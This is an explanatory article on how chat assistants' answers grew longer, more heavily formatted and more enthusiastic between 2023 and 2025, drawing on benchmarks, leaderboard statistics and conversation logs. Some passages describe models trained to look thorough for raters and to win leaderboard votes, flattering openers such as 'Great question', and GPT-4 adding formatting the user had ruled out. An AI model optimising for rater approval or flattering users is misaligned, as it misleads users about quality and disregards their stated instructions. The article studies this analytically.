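# Why chat assistants' answers became longer, more formatted and more enthusiastic, 2023 to 2025

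## What style drift is and how a chat assistant gets its style

Chat assistants are programs that use large language models to answer typed questions in writing. The first to reach a mass audience was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and assistants built on Meta's Llama models followed. Over the next three years, the content of their answers changed because the models became more capable, but their style changed too. Many answers grew longer, and headings, bullet points, bold phrases and emojis became common, along with a friendly first line and an offer of further help at the end. Style drift is the change in the length, formatting and tone of answers across successive assistants, as distinct from their content.

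OpenAI has a web page that compares the outputs of its older and newer models on fourteen prompts. In one prompt, a user with a prescription for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, wants to know about statins and what to ask at the follow-up appointment.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 opened with a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. It then gave three sentences on how statins work, ten numbered questions for the appointment, and more reminders to consult a professional. The answer was about 330 words long, and the numbered list was its only visible structure. GPT-5 (August 2025) produced about 580 words for the same request. Its answer had a title, the greeting "Nice — smart to get prepared", and seven headed sections containing seventeen bullet points in total. It ended by offering more tailored advice if the user named the drug and the dose.

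The newer answer is longer partly because it contains more information. It gives a rate for muscle pain, lists the warning signs that need a doctor's attention immediately, and names the drugs to try next if a statin fails. This makes it harder to study style alone, because the extra length may be justified. A simpler question removes most of the ambiguity. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, asked models to name the largest planet in the solar system. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered with one word, "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, added accurate details that the question didn't call for: four bullet points on the planet's size, mass, type and Great Red Spot, and a closing summary.

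### Length, formatting and tone

Researchers usually measure length in tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Output per frontier AI model* converts at about 1.33 tokens per English word. At that rate, the two statin answers are roughly 435 and 775 tokens long. Borisov and colleagues count characters instead, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. For style, the relevant length is that of the visible answer, the text that the user sees. Since late 2024, some models have first produced a long stretch of reasoning, often hidden, and including it would make length a poor measure of presentation.

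Formatting mostly means Markdown, a convention for marking up plain text. A hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen makes a bullet point, and two asterisks on either side of a phrase make it bold. The app turns these characters into formatting, and in an app that doesn't, the user sees the hashes and asterisks themselves. The model generates the characters as tokens, like any other text, so training can make a heading more likely in the same way that it makes a word more likely.

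Longer answers have room for more bullet points, so comparing raw counts can mislead. Formatting density, the number of formatting elements per 1,000 tokens, corrects for length. GPT-4's statin answer has ten list items in about 435 tokens, a density of about 23. GPT-5's has seventeen in about 775 tokens, a density of about 22, so the newer answer is longer but no more list-like. Its heading density is higher, at about 10 per 1,000 tokens counting the title, while GPT-4's answer has no headings.

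Tone is the hardest of the three to measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a post by the operator of a public leaderboard for chat assistants, counts emojis and sorts answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. It was prompted by an impression that recent models seemed "more emotionally expressive than their predecessors". Another way to measure tone is to count stock phrases, such as praise for the question, reassurance, or a closing offer of more help.

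These parts of style can change separately, as other pairs of answers on OpenAI's page show. When asked why people cannot have a yearly full-body MRI scan for cancer, GPT-4 and GPT-5 gave answers of about the same length, but GPT-5's began with "Great question" and organized its reasons under headings with bullets. When a user complained that integration by parts made no sense, GPT-5's answer was shorter than GPT-4's but warmer, with more headings. GPT-5's answer was also shorter, and much chattier, when the prompt asked what the model would say to a future OpenAI model. GPT-4 gave a reminder that it has no emotions and then listed five topics, while GPT-5 opened its imagined conversation with "Hey, what's it like to be you?" On the safety of raw meat, GPT-4 already used both a numbered and a bulleted list, and the visible additions in GPT-5's answer were headings and a closing offer to rank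 meats by risk. All five GPT-5 answers ended by inviting the user to continue, but only one GPT-4 answer did, the one on integration.

These examples illustrate the terms, but they can't be used to estimate how large the drift was, because OpenAI chose the prompts to display progress and the page shows one output per model.

### Where style comes from

A chat assistant acquires its style in stages, and the same page happens to preserve outputs from the early ones.

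In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The model learns to continue whatever it receives in the style of similar text. GPT-1 (2018) learned mostly from novels, and it continues the statin request with a scene of dialogue in which a shocked narrator finds out that someone used to be a nurse. GPT-2 (2019) learned from web pages, and its continuation resembles a health website, including reference numbers in brackets, although it drifts into a remark about camping and sailing assignments. A model at this stage has no house style and can produce almost any style found in its training text, depending on the words that come before.

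Fine-tuning on example answers narrows this down. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model further on them. The model learns to respond to a question by answering it, and it also picks up the typical length and layout of the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a 2021 model tuned to follow instructions, answered the MRI question in one sentence. Its answer on statins had three sentences and four bullet points for the doctor's visit, so models were using bullet points before ChatGPT. Another model can also write the examples. This is called distillation, and the new model can pick up the other model's style along with its answers.

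Preference tuning comes next. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, either a person or another model, picks the better one. Developers use these choices in two main ways. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use many such comparisons to train a reward model that can score any answer, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods use the rater's choice but not the reasons for it. If raters pick an answer partly because it looks thorough, the model is trained to look thorough as well as to be right.

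The system prompt comes last and involves no training. The developer or the operator of an app puts this text before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and it can include instructions to be brief, avoid emojis or use Markdown. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon. The same model may answer differently in an app and in a researcher's test because the system prompts differ. Borisov and colleagues, for instance, sent their questions without a system prompt, so their results reflect the style learned in training and may not match what users of the apps saw.

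### How a leaderboard turns votes into ratings

Raters' choices also matter outside training. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general scheme, in which the user picks a winner or declares a draw and both models' ratings change accordingly. Chatbot Arena then publishes a ranking.

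The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical tool for pairwise contests. It gives every model a single number for strength, written β, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Put differently, the logarithm of the odds that A wins equals β_A − β_B. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so A is 0.405 stronger than B. If B wins 70 of 100 votes against model C, the gap between them is 0.847. Even if A and C have never been compared directly, adding the two gaps puts A about 1.25 above C, and the formula gives A a 78 per cent chance of beating C. Leaderboards commonly convert these strengths to the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to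 one. On that scale, A is about 70 points above B.

Real votes from thousands of users never fit so neatly. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes how the site turns each vote into a row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. A logistic regression then finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes together. The site used to call the result an Elo score, after the chess system, and a lot of writing about it still does. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also ranks models with Bradley-Terry.

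The plain formula has no term for the reason behind a vote. If A and B gave answers with identical content, and A won its 60 votes because of its headings alone, A would still stand 70 points higher. (Style control, which LMSYS (2024), then the operator of Chatbot Arena, introduced in August of that year, adds terms for length and formatting to the regression.)

### The assistants under comparison

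Comparisons of style over time mostly use the following releases. The LifeArchitect website's page *GPT-4* lists the early OpenAI versions by date, and sheets.works gives the months of the later ones.

- November 2022: ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5. A version for software developers, GPT-3.5 Turbo, followed in March 2023.
- March 2023: GPT-4, with revised versions in June and November 2023 and in January 2024.
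- March to July 2024: Claude 3 (March), Llama 3 (April), GPT-4o (May), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) and Llama 3.1 (July).
- September 2024: o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before its visible answer.
- February to May 2025: GPT-4.5 (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), o3 and Llama 4 (April) and Claude 4 (May).
- August 2025: GPT-5.

"GPT-4" covers at least four dated versions, so a comparison that does not specify one is hard to interpret. "GPT-5" also covers more than one model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each request.

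Assistants available at the same time also differed in style. In March 2025 a writer for a legal news site put 50 questions about the US Supreme Court, first asked of ChatGPT in 2023, to three OpenAI models. According to SCOTUSblog's *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases*, GPT-4o was the "chatterbox". When asked how many justices Congress had impeached, it gave the answer (one) and then added a narrative with headings on the causes, outcome and significance. The other two models, o1 and o3-mini, kept closer to the question, and both got more of the 50 right. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) lists readability, verbosity, tone and formatting among the features that differ systematically between companies' models. An average for "assistants in 2025" therefore depends a good deal on which assistants it includes.

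### The competing explanations

There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Perhaps people like the newer style, and assistants changed to suit them. Preference tuning may have turned raters' mild preferences into strong habits in the models. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human raters and model judges both favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Leaderboards may have led developers to compete for votes in side-by-side comparisons, and the software engineer Sean Goedecke calls the resulting models "sloptimized". The style of GPT-4 and ChatGPT may have spread by distillation, as other developers trained on their outputs. Companies may have chosen the style on purpose, because headings and bullets suit a chat window and a friendly tone suits a consumer product. More capable models may write longer and more structured answers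 because they have more to include. Some of the apparent drift could also be a composition effect, in which the average answer changed because people asked different questions or used different models, while no single model changed its behaviour.

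## Answers of successive models to the same questions

The simplest way to avoid a composition effect is to ask every model the same questions. Several research groups have done this, but seldom to study style. Most were measuring exam scores, checking what an update had broken, or looking for political censorship, and they also recorded the length of the answers, so few of their questions resemble an ordinary chat.

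### Exam questions

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has compiled a table of the average number of tokens that models produced on three sets of exam questions. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. MATH level 5 is the hardest tier of a collection of competition problems for school pupils. The third set comes from mock versions of the AIME, a harder American school competition. The newest models in the table date from April 2025. The figures below are for models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. A dash marks a missing figure.

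| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 216 | 349 | – |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 532 | 765 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 588 | 671 | 736 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 726 | 791 | 991 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 797 | 1,300 | 3,812 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 200 | 259 | 364 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 432 | 493 | 581 |
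| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 354 | 451 | 593 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 591 | 823 | 1,436 |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | February 2024 | 211 | 311 | 545 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 357 | 445 | 811 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 441 | 571 | 827 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 625 | 964 | – |
| **Meta** | | | | |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 446 | 433 | 711 |
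| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 306 | 344 | 705 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 677 | 731 | – |
| Llama 3.3-70B | December 2024 | 807 | 947 | 1,157 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 885 | 889 | 1,313 |

In all four families, the last model wrote much longer answers than the first. On GPQA, answers became 3.7 times as long for OpenAI over 22 months, three times as long for Anthropic over 19 months and for Google over a year, and twice as long for Meta over 21 months. At 1.33 tokens per word, OpenAI's answers grew from about 160 words to about 600, although formulas make that conversion rough.

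This growth averages out to about a doubling each year for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was uneven. More than half of OpenAI's increase on GPQA came in a single step between June and November 2023. The average then barely changed until August 2024, when a revised GPT-4o averaged 589 tokens. Anthropic's answers got shorter for a while, from an average of 468 tokens on GPQA for Claude 3 Sonnet to 421 for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 354 for the revised one. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen models also got shorter, from 397 tokens for Qwen1.5-72B to 335 for Qwen2-72B, before rising to 714 for Qwen2.5-72B.

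The clearest exception is Llama 3-70B, whose GPQA answers were 31 per cent shorter than those of Llama 2-70B. Part of that drop may come from measuring length in tokens, because Llama 3 has a larger vocabulary and fits the same English text into fewer of them. Because of the drop, the growth rate also depends on which model is the starting point. Length doubled in the 21 months from Llama 2 to Llama 4 Maverick, but nearly tripled in the twelve months from Llama 3 to Maverick.

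Median answer length on GPQA also rose across all of the table's non-reasoning entries, from 371 tokens for models released in 2023 to 475 for 2024 and 794 for the first four months of 2025. This rise could reflect a different mix of models, since the medians are based on 11, 51 and 16 entries and the set of developers changed between periods.

Answer length also varied widely between models. Among the models of early 2025, Alibaba's Qwen Plus averaged 344 tokens and xAI's Grok-3 averaged 2,524, a sevenfold difference, larger than the growth in any of the four families. Length also varied with model size within a family. The smallest Llama 3.1 model averaged 1,043 tokens on GPQA, while the largest averaged 620. Because these are averages, a few extremely long answers from the weaker model could account for some of that gap.

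### Why reasoning models need a separate count

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without a reasoning phase, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning on output length. On GPQA, the model averaged 591 output tokens without reasoning and 13,013 with it, or 22 times as many. Nearly all of the extra tokens must be reasoning. On the same questions, OpenAI's o1 averaged 6,358 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7,595.

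If length counts include reasoning, a single trend line through reasoning and non-reasoning models would rise sharply from late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, even if visible answers had stayed the same length. Visible answers do not necessarily get longer when a model reasons first. Borisov and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 (December 2025) with and without reasoning on questions that need only a very short reply. Excluding separately reported reasoning, its answers typically ran about 87 characters over the necessary minimum without reasoning and about 90 with it.

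The boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models is blurry. Epoch AI lists Grok-3 as a non-reasoning model, yet it produced more tokens on GPQA than o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that averaged 1,857 tokens. Some models had evidently learned to write out long reasoning in the answer itself.

The main reason to distrust exam questions as a stand-in for chat is that a model without a reasoning phase has to do any working where the user can see it. Extra length on a hard problem may therefore be calculation and have little to do with presentation. Between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI's answers grew by 10 per cent on GPQA, 64 per cent on MATH level 5 and almost fourfold on the AIME problems. A general tendency toward longer answers should have lengthened all three by similar proportions, so growth concentrated in the most laborious problems looks much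 more like working.

Other steps in the table fit that explanation less well. From June to November 2023, GPT-4's answers grew 2.5-fold on GPQA and 2.2-fold on MATH level 5, about the same in each. From May to November 2024, GPT-4o's answers grew by 23 per cent on GPQA, 18 per cent on MATH level 5 and 35 per cent on the AIME problems, while its scores hardly changed. Both steps look like a general change in how the models answered. Token counts don't show whether the models gave fuller working, restated the question more or used more headings. They also don't show changes in tone here, because exam questions give a model no occasion for greetings, reassurance or offers of help.

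### GPT-4 before June 2023

OpenAI's column begins with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave terse answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared that version with the March version by sending both the same prompts in several fields, and did the same for GPT-3.5.

One prompt asked whether a given number is prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March, mostly step-by-step working, and 4 in June, about the length of "[No]". Another prompt asked it to count the happy numbers in a range, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when one repeatedly sums the squares of their digits. The average answer fell from 2,164 characters to 10. GPT-4's responses to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because the June version replaced a paragraph of reasons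 for refusing with a one-line apology. Its answers to questions from the American medical licensing exam also became much shorter.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions, such as those to reason step by step. The sharp drop in length on the mathematical tasks was therefore more a fault than a change of style. Even so, if the March version also wrote more on questions like GPQA's, as the medical exam results suggest, GPT-4's growth in answer length from March 2023 would be less than 3.7-fold.

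Over the same three months, GPT-3.5's answers grew by 22 per cent on the prime number questions, more than 60 per cent on the happy number questions, and 30 per cent on questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia passages. The two models came from one company and were updated in the same month, but their answers to the same prompts changed length in opposite directions.

In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 1,000 questions three times a day from 5 March 2023. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the researchers added "explain like I'm five" to each. They had 207 days of answers when they wrote up the results, and concluded that the answers were becoming more concise.

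Their evidence for this was indirect. They compared each answer with a human one and tracked precision, the share of the model's words that also appear in the human answer. A model that cuts padding should score higher, and the score did rise, from 0.282 to 0.297, when OpenAI changed the model in late March. But it dropped to 0.246 at the end of June and stayed there until October. By Tu and colleagues' reasoning, this much larger drop should mean that answers grew longer, as Chen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. But word overlap is a weak guide to length, because it also falls when a model explains the same thing in different words. In the one example that Tu and colleagues print, the later version had switched to explaining through an imagined scenario.

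### Formatting on the same prompt

The update that shortened many of GPT-4's answers also added formatting to its code. Chen and colleagues gave both versions 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and asked for only the code. The March version returned bare code, but the June version enclosed it in a code fence, a line of three backticks above and below the code that makes a chat window display it as a separate block. The June version also wrote more comments in the code, and the average answer grew by about 20 per cent.

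Chen and colleagues passed the output straight to LeetCode's automatic checker, which treats the backticks around the code as an error. The share of GPT-4's answers that the checker accepted fell from 52 per cent to 10 per cent. Once the researchers removed everything that was not code, 70 per cent of the June answers passed, so the code had improved and the added formatting had caused the failures. They guessed that GPT-4 had added the backticks for display. This is an early and unusually clear case of a model using chat formatting where the user had explicitly ruled it out.

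Layout changed more thoroughly in a later comparison. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that accept images as well as text. To study political censorship, they mostly asked the models to describe photographs of politically sensitive people and events. Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's small Qwen vision-language models, released between 2024 and 2026. Each completed the same 2,412 trials, half in English and half in Chinese, with reasoning switched off.

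The first two generations, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, answered in plain paragraphs in more than 98 per cent of trials. The next two, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, produced structured documents in about 63 per cent of trials, with bullets, bold labels such as "Background:", horizontal rules and a closing summary. Excluding refusals, the median answer grew from 203 characters in the first generation to 330 in the second and 959 in the third, then fell slightly to 911 in the fourth.

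Yang and colleagues checked whether the formatting itself made the answers longer, because they wanted to compare the substance of the answers. They first deleted the Markdown characters, then removed the short label lines and the closing summaries.

| Generation | Raw characters | Without Markdown characters | Also without labels and closing summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 203 | 203 | 203 |
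| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 330 | 328 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 959 | 927 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 911 | 838 | 806 |

Removing the formatting characters shortened the median answer by about 7 per cent in the third generation and 12 per cent in the fourth. The stripped answers were still about four times as long as a first-generation answer, so most of the added length was prose. Removing the characters afterwards can't show whether the layout encouraged that extra prose, for example whether a heading for "Atmosphere" led a model to add a sentence or two about atmosphere.

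The comparison is imperfect because the models grew from about 7 billion parameters to 9 billion, and the fourth has a different architecture. A request to describe a picture also has no natural stopping point, so answers to it can expand more than answers to most questions. But the prompts, languages and sampling settings were the same throughout, and a jump from under 2 per cent of answers to about 63 per cent is too large to be random variation in sampling.

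### Questions with a one-word answer

Extra length can be useful in image descriptions. YapBench, a benchmark published by Borisov and colleagues in January 2026, instead uses prompts that need only a very short answer and measures how much longer the response is. Its 304 English prompts fall into three categories. The 60 prompts in category A have little or no content, such as a row of dots or the word "help", and call for a brief request to clarify. The 126 in category B ask for one fact, for example "Who wrote 1984?" The 118 in category C ask for one line of code, such as the command that counts the lines in a file.

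For each prompt the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. The YapScore of a model M on prompt i is the number of characters by which its answer exceeds that baseline:

$$\text{YapScore}_i(M) = \max\{0,\ L_i(M) - B_i\}$$

Here L is the length of the visible answer and B the length of the baseline. The count ignores Markdown characters, so a bullet point costs nothing in itself. To summarise a model, the researchers take its median YapScore in each category and average the three medians:

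$$\text{YapIndex}(M) = \frac{Y_A(M) + Y_B(M) + Y_C(M)}{3}$$

For the question about the largest planet, the baseline is "Jupiter", which has 7 characters, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's one-word answer scored 0. A model that replied "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." would use 50 characters and score 43. DeepSeek-V3.2's reply has roughly 600 characters and scores a little under that. A score of about 40 therefore indicates a full sentence, while a score in the hundreds means that the model added a paragraph or more.

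Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest YapIndex, 22.7, which is the average of its medians in the three categories (18, 36 and 14). GPT-4 came third at 51.2, with a margin of error of about 20 either way. On simple questions, two of the three tersest models in a test from the end of 2025 were OpenAI models from 2023.

The researchers plotted the index against release date for the 57 models whose dates they had. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, which means that release date was associated with about 4 per cent (0.21 squared) of the variation between models. If there were no trend, a sample of 57 models would still produce a correlation at least that far from zero roughly one time in nine. The result is therefore weak evidence that assistants steadily became more long-winded.

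The ten lowest scores may help explain why the line is so flat. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, they all belong to models released in 2025, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, second lowest at 44.7, and GPT-5.2, ninth lowest. None belongs to a model from 2024. This pattern would fit a rise in length followed by a partial fall, which a straight line cannot represent, and OpenAI had begun to shorten answers with GPT-5. It would also fit developers simply making different choices. The selection of models also limits the comparison, because a test at the end of 2025 could include only models that companies still offered, and few from 2023 were left.

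A single wordiness score hides large differences between types of question. GPT-5 had the lowest median of any model on one-fact questions, at 8.5 characters over the minimum, compared with 36 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet it did not make the overall top ten. Grok 4 Fast went only 1.5 characters over the minimum on one-line code, but 154 over on a typical one-fact question. GPT-5.2 was fairly brief on both, at 21 characters over on code and 50 on facts, but it wrote 190 more than necessary when the prompt was a row of dots or a bare "help". Borisov and colleagues call this habit filling the vacuum: the model guesses what the user might want when a short clarifying question would be enough.

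The baselines are strict, and many people would not mind a full sentence or a line explaining what a command does. This matters more for the level of the scores than for the comparison between models, because the baselines are the same for every model.

GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mini appear both in this benchmark and in Epoch AI's table, so they can be compared on both hard and easy questions. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from April 2025, wrote 4.6 times as many tokens as the June 2023 GPT-4 on GPQA and 4.5 times as many on MATH level 5. On one-line code, its typical excess was 155 characters against GPT-4's 82. On one-fact questions it was 42 against 28, a difference of two or three words. On empty or ambiguous prompts, GPT-4.1 mini had the smaller excess, at 30 characters against 44. The same change of model can therefore look like a more than fourfold increase in length or a slight decrease.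 Most of what people type into a chat assistant lies between graduate-level problems and empty prompts, so the change users saw depended on what they asked.

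## Length, formatting and tone in logged conversations, 2023 to 2025

Logs of real conversations show what users saw in reply to their own questions, but the questions vary as well as the models. Asking every model the same questions therefore shows more clearly how the models differ. The most useful logs for counting style features come from Chatbot Arena, whose operator has released two large sets of conversations about a year apart. The economist El Hadi Caoui described how the answers had changed, then used both sets to estimate what Arena voters value in an answer.

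### Chatbot Arena in 2024 and 2025

The first set contains 106,134 votes from June to August 2024, and the second contains 135,634 from April to July 2025. Slightly more than half of the conversations in each set were in English. Most were very short, with an average of 1.37 turns in 2024 and 1.26 in 2025.

Caoui counted the tokens, headings, bold spans and list items in each answer and noted whether it contained a table or an emoji. Tone can't be counted this way, so Caoui classified it with gpt-oss-20b, a small language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. The model sorted each answer by sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and separately by how firmly it made its claims (assertive, neutral or tentative). Positive answers contain favourable expressions, such as praise for the question, while tentative ones contain hedges and disclaimers.

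The last two columns below give formatting density, worked out from the averages.

| Feature of the answers | 2024 | 2025 | Per 1,000 tokens, 2024 | Per 1,000 tokens, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 | – | – |
| Headings | 0.72 | 3.39 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Bold spans | 6.23 | 17.95 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| Bulleted items | 5.00 | 14.50 | 8.9 | 14.6 |
| Numbered items | 3.52 | 4.62 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
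| Share with a table | 2% | 10% | – | – |
| Share with an emoji | 2% | 15% | – | – |
| Share with positive sentiment | 12% | 18% | – | – |
| Share that are assertive | 42% | 48% | – | – |
| Share that are tentative | 16% | 14% | – | – |

The average answer grew by 77 per cent, from roughly 420 words to 750. These counts may be totals for all the turns of a conversation, as the ones in Chatbot Arena's data files are. If so, the growth per turn was slightly larger, because conversations had fewer turns in 2025.

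With tens of thousands of answers in each period, chance can't plausibly explain changes this large. Bold text was very unevenly distributed across answers, though. In 2025 the number of bold spans per answer had a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 32. Because a count can't fall below zero, a spread that wide implies that many answers had little or no bold text and a minority had a great deal. The typical answer probably had fewer than 18 bold spans.

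### How much of the formatting came from length

If formatting had stayed as dense as it was in 2024, the longer answers of 2025 would have contained about 11 bold spans, 9 bulleted items and 1.3 headings. Instead they contained about 18, 14.5 and 3.4. Length therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the increase in bold spans and bulleted items but only a fifth of the increase in headings, and denser formatting accounts for the rest.

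Unlike bullets, numbered items became less frequent per 1,000 tokens, although there were more of them per answer in 2025. Bullets and numbered items combined rose from about 15 to 19 per 1,000 tokens, a much smaller change than for bullets alone. Some of the new bullets may have replaced numbers.

Tables and emojis need a different calculation, because the data record only whether an answer had any. An answer 77 per cent longer can be treated as 1.77 old answers. If 2 per cent of old answers had an emoji, the chance that the longer one has none is 0.98 to the power of 1.77, or about 96.5 per cent. Length alone would then have raised the share with an emoji from 2 per cent to about 3.5 per cent, and the same goes for tables. The observed shares were 15 and 10 per cent.

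These densities are calculated over the text as a whole, so long answers have more weight. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and no bold text, and another has 1,900 tokens and 38 bold spans. Together they have 19 bold spans per 1,000 tokens, but the average of their two densities (0 and 20) is 10. If formatting grew mainly in the longest answers, the table overstates how much more heavily formatted an ordinary answer became.

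Caoui also measured readability, but the new formatting makes the results hard to interpret. The average Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer, dropped from 49 to 44. The scale is meant to run from 0 to 100, yet the 2024 scores had a standard deviation of 94, which is possible only if some fell far outside that range. Lists, tables and code can produce such scores, since a program that looks for full stops may read a whole bulleted list as one very long sentence. The drop could therefore reflect more lists as easily as more difficult writing.

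### The effect of different prompts

People also asked for different things in the two periods. The same judge model assigned each English conversation to a topic.

| Topic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Maths | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Casual conversation | 4.3% | 3.9% |
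| Other, including images | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Requests for advice may well get longer answers, with more lists, than requests to rewrite an email. If so, part of the rise in the averages comes from a change in the mix of requests rather than in the models' behaviour. Comparing the averages for each topic across periods would separate the two effects.

Suppose, for example, that prompts cover only two topics. In the first year, 60 per cent are about writing and their answers average 400 tokens, while 40 per cent ask for advice and their answers average 700. The overall average is 520 tokens. In the second year, the shares are reversed, and answers average 600 tokens for writing and 1,000 for advice. The overall average is now 840 tokens, so the rise to explain is 320.

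With the new mix of prompts but the old lengths, the average would be 580. That puts 60 tokens of the rise down to the mix and the other 260 to behaviour. One could equally change the lengths first and the mix second, which gives 240 for behaviour and 80 for the mix. Neither order is more correct, so the usual practice is to average the two, giving 70 tokens for the mix and 250 for behaviour. In general, for topics $c$ with shares $w_c$ and average lengths $m_c$, and with primes for the later year:

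$$\text{change} = \underbrace{\sum_c (w'_c - w_c)\,\frac{m_c + m'_c}{2}}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \frac{w_c + w'_c}{2}\,(m'_c - m_c)}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Caoui does not give average lengths by topic for each year, so we don't know how much of the change in length in the real data came from the shift in topics. But if answers within each topic had stayed the same, the overall average of any feature could not have grown by a larger factor than the share of the fastest-growing topic. That was practical guidance, whose share grew by a factor of 1.88. Bold spans and bullets grew by a factor of 2.9, headings by 4.7, tables by about 5 and emojis by about 7, so the shift between these topics can't have produced any of those increases by itself.

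Length grew by a factor of 1.77, just under the most that a change in the mix of conversations could explain. For the mix to explain all of that growth, practical guidance would have had to supply more than three-quarters of all the text in 2024 from a tenth of the conversations, which is hard to believe. Positive sentiment grew by a factor of only 1.5. The mix could explain all of that rise only if practical guidance supplied more than a quarter of the upbeat answers in 2024, which is possible.

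Broad topic categories can still miss changes within a topic. Requests for a recipe and for a twelve-week training plan both count as practical guidance, but the training plan would get a far longer answer. More people may have been asking for training plans in 2025.

Changing the model that labels prompts can also change the measured shares. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the post that accompanied LMArena's 2025 release, reported a sharp fall in the share of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. Most of the fall came from replacing the labelling model. The old one caught 89 per cent of such prompts, but only 57 per cent of its flags were right. The new one caught 70 per cent, and 89 per cent of its flags were right. The share that a labeller flags equals the true share times the first figure divided by the second, so the new labeller would flag only half as many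 prompts even if users had typed the same things. Caoui avoided this problem by using one labeller for both years.

The measured share of coding also depends on how topics are defined. LMArena counted 26 per cent of recent prompts as coding, twice the share in the table above, and reported that coding had increased. Its labels can overlap, so a hard maths problem involving code gets three labels, while each conversation in the table has only one topic.

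One change between the two periods was to the site itself. A new version of Chatbot Arena, officially launched on 27 May 2025, lets people continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then answer, and both receive the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation. According to LMArena, around 30 per cent of votes came from these later rounds. Models tend to continue in the style of the text before them, so a heavily formatted winner could make the next two answers more heavily formatted. The data record the round of each vote, so researchers could remove this effect by comparing only first rounds.

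### The effect of different models

Only four models appeared in both periods, out of 55 in the first and 52 in the second. Much of that turnover is the style drift itself, since companies replaced their older assistants with new ones. But the mix of companies also changed. xAI, whose Grok models write some of the longest answers, was absent from the 2024 data. Its arrival would have raised the average length even if every other company's models had stayed the same.

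Chat models from different companies format their answers in noticeably different ways. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that correctly identified which chat model had written an answer 73 per cent of the time from the Markdown elements alone. For models that had only been pretrained, the figure was 38.5 per cent, which fits the idea that formatting habits come mostly from later training. ChatGPT's answers used many headings, lists and bold text, while Claude's used little formatting.

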